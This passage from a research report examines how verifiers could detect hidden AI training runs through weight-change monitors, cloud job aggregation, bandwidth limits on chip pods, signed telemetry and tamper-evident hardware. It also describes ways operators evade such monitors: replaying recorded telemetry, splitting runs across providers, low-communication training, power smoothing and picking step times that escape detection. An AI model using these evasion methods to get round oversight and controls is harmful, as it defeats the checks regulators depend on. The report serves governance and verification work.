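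An operator could also hide work by falsely claiming to recompute activations. Scher and Thiergart explain that with recomputation, a training run that needs 10^25 operations may perform 1.5 × 10^25. An operator who stored the activations instead could use the difference for other work. Power meters wouldn't settle whether this had happened, because the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy depends on the job. A power reading might yield only a list of possible jobs, each with a different number of operations.

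### What weight readings would add

A verifier with evidence that a chip was not training does not need to know how efficiently the chip was used. If a reliable monitor showed that the weights stayed fixed during all 16 million chip-hours of inference, and that no other training was under way in the chips' memory, the verifier could count all those hours as explained. This would reduce the unexplained time in the example from 4.2 million to 1 million chip-hours.

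Even an unreliable classifier could be useful at this scale. Suppose the operator hid a training run of 10^25 operations, which takes at least 5.6 million chip-hours at 50% utilization, among the declared inference. The telemetry classifier described earlier detected 43% of training under the disguise that was hardest to detect, although it did much better when disguised training used several chips. At 43%, it would flag about 2.4 million of the hidden chip-hours. At its false-alarm rate of 3.06%, it would wrongly flag only about half a million of 16 million chip-hours of real inference.

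This comparison works only if the verifier knows the normal false-alarm rate for that operator's work, and recurring errors could make that rate much higher. The verifier would also need to know about all the chips, because accounting for those in one data centre provides no information about another that the operator never declared.

### Runs divided among cloud providers

Dividing a training run among several cloud accounts or companies is one form of compute structuring, a term Seferis and Fist (2026) use in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. The term comes from banking, where structuring means splitting a transaction to avoid a reporting rule. The parts of a run can run one after another, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, or at the same time while exchanging updates. A developer might also disguise training as other work.

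Their method rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can support the largest training runs.
- Providers record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share reports on large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months, before newer models overtake the result.

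Providers already collect much of the technical data, but they only partly share it, and sharing it between countries would need political agreement.

The method first sorts jobs using three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. It labels a job as training if the customer says so or if the job exceeds all three thresholds. It labels a job that exceeds one or two as potential training and sets aside a job that exceeds none. Because small jobs may add up to a large training run, the threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal one. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24.

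The second stage examines each customer's jobs over every possible period. It adds up the operations of jobs that ran in sequence, of parallel jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data, and of combinations of the two. The regulator inspects the customer if the total passes the legal threshold, or if the average speed is high enough to train a leading model within three to four years. For 10^26 operations in three years, this speed would be about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at full speed.

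Seferis and Fist conclude that the method would detect every type of splitting they considered, except parallel jobs that exchange almost no data. They reasoned through the cases but didn't test the method on records of real jobs, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

Adding up the parts of a run is simple. Most of the difficulty is in the first stage, because any part that a provider wrongly sets aside is never counted. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't reduce the computation, speed or bandwidth that training needs. The bandwidth claim is doubtful, because they also cite training methods that reduce bandwidth about 500-fold. They respond that a leading model would still exchange large amounts of data regularly, and that these methods had been tested only on models with up to about a billion weights, a size that developers have since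 far exceeded.

False alarms are almost certain. A company that serves a popular model from several thousand H100s could exceed the speed threshold without training anything. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they consider a missed run much worse and because few customers are this large. A reliable weight monitor could rule out training for many of these customers without an inspection.

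### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

A verifier could also make large training runs impractical by limiting how much data groups of chips can exchange. Copies of a model in training have to share gradients, while separate inference servers mainly receive and send text. The verifier could therefore allow fast connections within a small group, or pod, and only very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without access to the chips' memory or code.

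Scher and Thiergart worked out an example with pods of 128 H100s and Llama 3.1 405B. The model's gradients take up about 810 GB at two bytes each, and a training step takes about 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive 131 GB a second. For inference, they estimated that a pod processes 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, the pod would need 85 KB a second, about 1.5 million times less than for training.

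They then allowed for DiLoCo, a method in which each pod trains separately for many steps before combining its results with the others'. If the pods share updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, training would need 13.1 MB a second. A limit of 125 KB a second would make even this version about 100 times slower, but would still leave enough bandwidth to send text. Dividing the model's layers among pods wouldn't get around the limit either. In their example, such a run processed tokens about 2,000 times more slowly than Llama's original training, even after a 100-fold allowance for compression and other savings.

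At 125 KB a second, loading the Llama model would take about 75 days, so operators would need occasional periods of fast access, which could also let pods exchange training updates. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project supervised by MIRI's technical governance team, suggests first sending the weights to a server the verifier trusts, which would check them before passing them on. Loading a model also moves data in only one direction, whereas training has to send updates both ways.

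Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each:

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2–3 GB a second on average |
| DiLoCo training, sharing updates every 500 steps | Bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB a second |
| Text inference | About 10 KB a second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB a second |

An alarm set at 1 MB a second caught all the training, including the DiLoCo run, even though DiLoCo cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 GB. None of the inference set it off once the models had loaded.

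The image result suggests that the gap may be much smaller for some legitimate work. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, a 128-chip pod generating images would reach peaks of about 22 MB a second, more than Scher and Thiergart's estimate for DiLoCo training. A verifier could still keep a strict limit on incoming data, since image requests are short.

The limits also don't prevent training inside a pod. At the speed Scher and Thiergart assumed, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in seven and a half months and 10^25 in about six years. To enforce the 10^24 threshold, the verifier would need smaller pods or a monitor inside each pod that could detect training.

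Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test LoRA or reinforcement learning, and both can need much less traffic than full training. At 125 KB a second, sending all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model to a rollout chip would take about 36 hours, but sending only the 1% that changed, as in the earlier example, would take about 21 minutes. They also called their prototype "trivially spoofable" because it ran as software on the operator's own servers.

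Training methods that need less communication could make the bandwidth limits ineffective. Ansari cites a warning that network restrictions are "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training can now be done with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Rahman concludes that scattered small clusters could together exceed the thresholds in current and proposed rules, and doubts that capping their internet bandwidth would prevent this. The limits proposed for pods allow much less bandwidth than an ordinary internet connection, but another 100-fold reduction in the bandwidth that training needs would remove most of the slowdown that Scher and Thiergart calculated.

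The verifier couldn't lower the limit very far in response, because text inference already needs 85 of the 125 KB a second. Compressing the text would help, since Scher and Thiergart think one token could probably take less than one bit instead of 17.

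## Trusting the reading when the operator controls the machine

The operator can fake any monitor readings that pass through its own software, including those of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's traffic alarm. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could make up telemetry without measuring anything, or record a permitted job and replay the recording while a hidden one runs. A better classifier wouldn't catch a replayed recording of inference, because the readings in it came from real inference.

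### From the sensor to the verifier

In Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry study, each reading starts at a sensor or counter on the GPU. The GPU's firmware passes it to NVIDIA's driver on the host computer, and a monitoring program requests it through the NVML library once a second. To monitor a real data centre, the program would also need to run the classifier and send the result to the verifier over a network. An operator who owns the machine controls the driver, the monitoring program and the network, and physically possesses everything else. In a request for follow-up funding on Manifund, a website where donors fund research, Rahman names NVIDIA's software libraries and the host's operating system as places where an operator could insert false readings.

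Rahman and Tajdari list three protections a verifier would need against such an operator. One is a tamper-resistant path for reading the counters, for example through a protected part of the GPU's firmware. Without it, any software with enough privileges could return false values.

The verifier also needs each chip to sign its reports with a key stored in its hardware, so that nobody can swap one report for another on the way. To prevent replay, the verifier can send a fresh random number with each request for the chip to include in the signed report. An old report would contain the wrong number. Each chip needs its own key, because otherwise a chip running inference could answer for one that was training.

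The last protection covers the monitoring software. Before it starts, the hardware has to check that the program, the classifier and the code that prepares the readings are the approved versions. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

None of the three works alone. A valid signature proves which device sent a number, but the number could be false if the operator altered it before the device signed it. The operator could also stop the reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any device that stops sending it.

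These protections could guarantee an accurate count of writes to a region of memory, but the operator's software would still decide whether the weights were in that region.

### Who holds the instrument

The closer an instrument is to the weights, the more it depends on hardware the operator possesses. A verifier can entirely own a probe on a power cable, but that probe can't read memory.

| Instrument | What it could observe | Whom the verifier has to trust | Main obstacle |
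|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | Memory, counters and telemetry | The chip's maker | Outsiders can't easily check it |
| Secure processor beside the chip | HBM and network traffic | The makers of the processor and its enclosure | Sealing hot hardware that often needs repair |
| Probe on the chip's power cable | Electric current | Whoever guards the probe | Continuous access to the site |
| Meter on the data centre's supply | Total power | Whoever guards the meter | Equipment between the chips and the meter |

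NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU to manage it. One of them, the GPU System Processor, has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers, according to a description cited by Petrie and Aarne. If NVIDIA added write counters, a monitor on this processor could read them without sending any memory contents off the chip. The operator couldn't install such a monitor without NVIDIA's help, because the processor accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

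A rival government would have to trust NVIDIA's account of what that firmware does. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tried to work out the H100's security functions from the open parts of its driver, NVIDIA's patents and their own experiments. They couldn't establish which of two processors produces the chip's signed statement about itself, because the patents contradict a conference talk. They note that the answer doesn't affect security, but their failure to find it illustrates how little an outsider can check.

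FlexHEG, in which a secure processor takes the snapshots, would reduce this dependence on the chip's maker. The processor's design would be public, so each side could compare it with scans of randomly chosen devices. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers that run the same instructions and settle disagreements by majority vote. They favour building this function into the network card, which handles traffic between servers and can also read HBM. Future HBM may be a better place to watch weights, since its makers are trying to add small processors to the memory. These could take snapshots without going through the accelerator.

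A secure processor also needs an enclosure to protect it and the chip from physical tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors whether someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one reacts at once, for instance by erasing its keys or disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking how chips have been used, and recommend a tamper-responsive enclosure only where the hardware must also prevent future violations.

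Sealing an AI chip is difficult because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat and hardware failures are common. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Operators would need spare chips inside each enclosure, or a repair procedure that couldn't be used to hide tampering.

Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. Ansari argues for the standard used in nuclear inspections, where tampering has to leave evidence but need not be impossible. A large training run needs many chips, and opening them one at a time is slow and expensive.

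Suppose an operator tampers with 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, about as many as a four-month training run of 10^25 operations would need. If inspectors examine 50 chips at random and always recognise tampering, they have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If they recognise tampering only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 40%, and they would have to examine about 460 chips to raise it to 99%.

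Sampling can't reveal a weakness that someone built into every chip. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat through such a weakness than through attacks on individual devices. The risk is hard to remove, because a state under inspection may insist on helping to design the hardware used to inspect it.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids most of these problems because it belongs to the verifier. The verifier would still need access to the site and a way to protect the probe and its output.

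A meter on the data centre's supply is easier to guard, but the operator controls all the equipment between it and the chips. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a battery or similar energy store could smooth out the regular swings in power draw that training causes, without slowing the training. Some operators may install one anyway to protect the electricity grid. The verifier could respond by metering the store, because the store would have to charge and discharge in time with the training steps.

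Readings from several instruments are harder to fake than readings from one. For the follow-up project on Manifund, Rahman plans to fit six consumer GPUs with a thermal camera, microphones, temperature and magnetic sensors, and a current probe. An operator who falsified the telemetry would then also have to make the chips' heat, sound and current match it.

### Readiness and development time

Ansari rates twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. None of the mechanisms below has the lowest rating, "speculative".

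| Mechanism | Ansari's rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | Deployable now with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for coarse detection, near-term for recognising AI work |
| Signed statements from chips | Near-term with existing commercial functions, requires R&D to withstand states |
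| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Shavit's snapshots and training transcripts | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |

None of the twenty monitors weight changes. The closest one counts operations on the chip, and would need similar counters and the same protection as a weight-change monitor.

Part of this assessment is now out of date. Ansari wrote that the accuracy of workload classification under deliberate evasion "has not been systematically tested". Rahman and Tajdari published such tests in June 2026, and Gargiulo and Kulp in September. Both teams detected most disguised training but had trouble with diluted LoRA. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since tested a detector with its false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, though only on simulated data centres.

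The protective hardware is further from ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another 4 years to deploy them widely. If work started at the end of 2026, wide deployment would come sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne give a similar estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for building FlexHEG into new accelerators. Much of that time would be spent replacing older chips with the new ones.

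Adding the hardware to existing chips would be faster. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that deployment would take two to four years, provided that integration with existing data centres proved simple. They put the cost of a serious development project at 10 to 100 million dollars, much less than the cost of a large data centre.

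Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. They could also ask for temporary access to an operator's code, which would give a classifier correctly labelled examples of that operator's work. These examples would help reduce the high false-alarm rates that classifiers can have on unfamiliar work, but operators may consider their code too secret to show.

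### What confidential computing protects

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs already have some of the functions a trusted monitor would need. In confidential-computing mode, the customer's program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the main processor encrypts. The software also encrypts data travelling between that processor and the GPU. The GPU starts only with firmware signed by NVIDIA and restricts outside access to its memory. It can produce an attestation, a signed report that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip in an approved state. The signing key derives from a unique identity key that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture.

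A verifier could use this to check which chip was reporting and whether its firmware was genuine. But the mode is designed to protect a customer from the machine's owner, so it treats the customer's virtual machine as trusted. Gu and colleagues explain that this virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. The mode is therefore poorly suited to detecting training, because the operator's software would be inside the protected area and the verifier would be outside it.

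The verifier could ask the operator to run approved monitoring software inside the virtual machine. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing signed records of how a model was trained. The records use hardware keys to show which software and data a machine loaded. Such a record can support an honest operator's account, but a dishonest operator could still train with other software and leave that run out.

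Gu and colleagues note that even in its intended use, the protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks and can't prevent the machine's owner from shutting it down. It also depends on the main processor's security, in which researchers have repeatedly found flaws. The H100 system that Gu and colleagues tested could protect only one GPU at a time, and support for several is newer. According to Jain and colleagues, confidential computing adds about 10 to 20% to response times, so most inference runs without it.

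This mode leaves HBM unencrypted but blocks other devices from accessing it. A monitor inside the GPU could therefore still read the weights, but a verifier's separate processor would need an exception from NVIDIA. Thieves might use any such exception to reach the weights, just as they might use CloakLM's address table if it were shared.

One way around the conflict is to keep the observer inside the protected area and let out only short answers, such as the number of changed blocks. The operator would have to trust that the answers didn't secretly contain pieces of the model, but could limit how much could leak by limiting the size of the answers.

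Suppose each chip sends one 100-byte report a minute, or 144 KB a day. Even if every byte carried stolen data, one chip would need about 300 years to leak the 16 GB of an 8-billion-weight model. A thousand chips running copies of the same model could each leak a different part and finish in less than four months. With one report an hour, they would need about 18 years.

### What the readings reveal

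O'Gara and colleagues list privacy among the unsolved problems of hardware monitoring. They warn that badly designed mechanisms could expose trade secrets or give governments a new tool for surveillance. An operator is more likely to accept a reading that reveals less about its work, but the verifier can also learn less from that reading.

| Reading | What it reveals about the operator's work |
|---|---|
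| Telemetry, once a second | How busy each chip is, and when |
| Fast power measurements | Possibly the model's design, and more |
| Write counts for each region | The approximate size of the model, the type of optimizer and the time between updates |
| Hashes of memory blocks | Which blocks changed, and whether they match a model the verifier already has |
| Full snapshots | The weights, and any customer data in memory |

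Even telemetry could contain commercial information, such as when a company starts a large run or how much its customers use a service.

A fast probe could reveal much more than whether the machine is training a model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals, and others that reconstructed users' text from the way a model divided its work among specialised parts. They don't report trying these attacks on their own recordings. Their classifier lost little accuracy at much lower sampling rates, so a verifier could use a slower probe and collect less of this information.

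A competitor could learn a lot from write counts, even though they contain no values from memory. In the example of eight H100s, each chip regularly overwrites about 13 GB of weights and optimizer state. At 14 bytes per weight, that suggests about a billion weights per chip, or 8 billion in total. The time between updates would help the competitor estimate how fast training was progressing.

Full snapshots are the most useful evidence but the hardest to share, because they can contain the operator's weights and, in the KV cache, customers' conversations. They would have to stay on site or go only to computers that both sides trust. Reporting only the number of changed blocks would reveal much less, but the verifier couldn't re-examine the data to settle a dispute.

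After a false alarm, an honest developer might have to reveal secret work to prove that it wasn't forbidden training. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead build a small, harmless program that triggers the same alarm. This would show that the detector can raise false alarms, although it wouldn't prove that the original alarm was false.

### Can a determined operator pay for the disguise?

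Rahman and Tajdari argue that once the hardware protects the readings, an operator can hide training only by making it much less efficient, which they consider unviable at frontier scale. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises support this, since they cut training speed by 28 to 69%. A company racing its competitors could have no reason to train a model that slowly. The operator would also have to hide the training from every instrument at once, and in a large run the verifier can examine months of readings from thousands of chips.

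Kimpson and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view, because they assumed that the operator knew their detector, its settings and the meter's specification. Of eight basic strategies for hiding the rhythm of training, only varying the amount of work in each step hid more than a quarter of the five-minute recordings. The most effective version hid 73% of recordings without slowing the chips, but a small language model trained this way needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. Over a full day of monitoring, the detector still caught 87% of these disguised runs.

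However, a state may accept a slower or more expensive run to keep it hidden. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 20% slower training was only an estimate of what a government would accept. If a treaty bans a run, the government's only alternative to a slow hidden run is no run. A government that expects a decisive military advantage may accept a run that costs twice as much, and someone planning a catastrophe may not care about cost.

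Disguising training may also set the operator back less than the measured slowdown suggests. Gargiulo and Kulp count only training when they measure the slowdown, but two of their disguises mix training with inference, and the time spent on inference isn't wasted if the operator has real customers for it. An operator could offset even the 93% slowdown by waiting about seven months, if the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues' treaty proposal assumes.

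Critics also object to relying on a secret classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's disaster scenario was an operator with a copy of the classifier. But under a treaty between rival states, both would want to examine the classifier to make sure that it wasn't spying on them or designed to produce false accusations, so the operator would have a copy from the start. Petrie and Aarne likewise think that a state could probably discover a secret classifier, and that secrecy would be impossible in agreements that depend on openness. Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier publicly so that others can try to defeat it.

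Even if the operator knows exactly how the detector works, the verifier could choose at random which chips to measure and when, and keep those choices secret. The verifier could also store the protected readings and examine them again with later classifiers, as Petrie and Aarne propose. An operator can test a disguise against today's detector but not against future ones. Storing the readings would therefore discourage an operator who fears being caught later, but not one who expects the finished model to make any later penalty irrelevant.

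For treaties, the critics are right about openness, so a detector should be judged by its results against an operator who knows how it works. A cloud company watching its customers has more reason to hope its classifier will stay secret. The tests show that the known disguises carry a substantial penalty, but they don't rule out a state accepting it. Kimpson and colleagues measured the 93% penalty on a model with only 30 million weights, and better tuning of the training settings reduced it to 81%. Their 87% detection rate is also an average over training runs with different step times, and the runs that escaped detection had only some of those step times. An operator who knew the detector could deliberately choose those step times.

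Publishing a detector's design would weaken the detector less if it measured weight changes directly, because no operator can train a model without changing some of its weights. But the design would still show the operator which memory the detector covers and how often it reads that memory.
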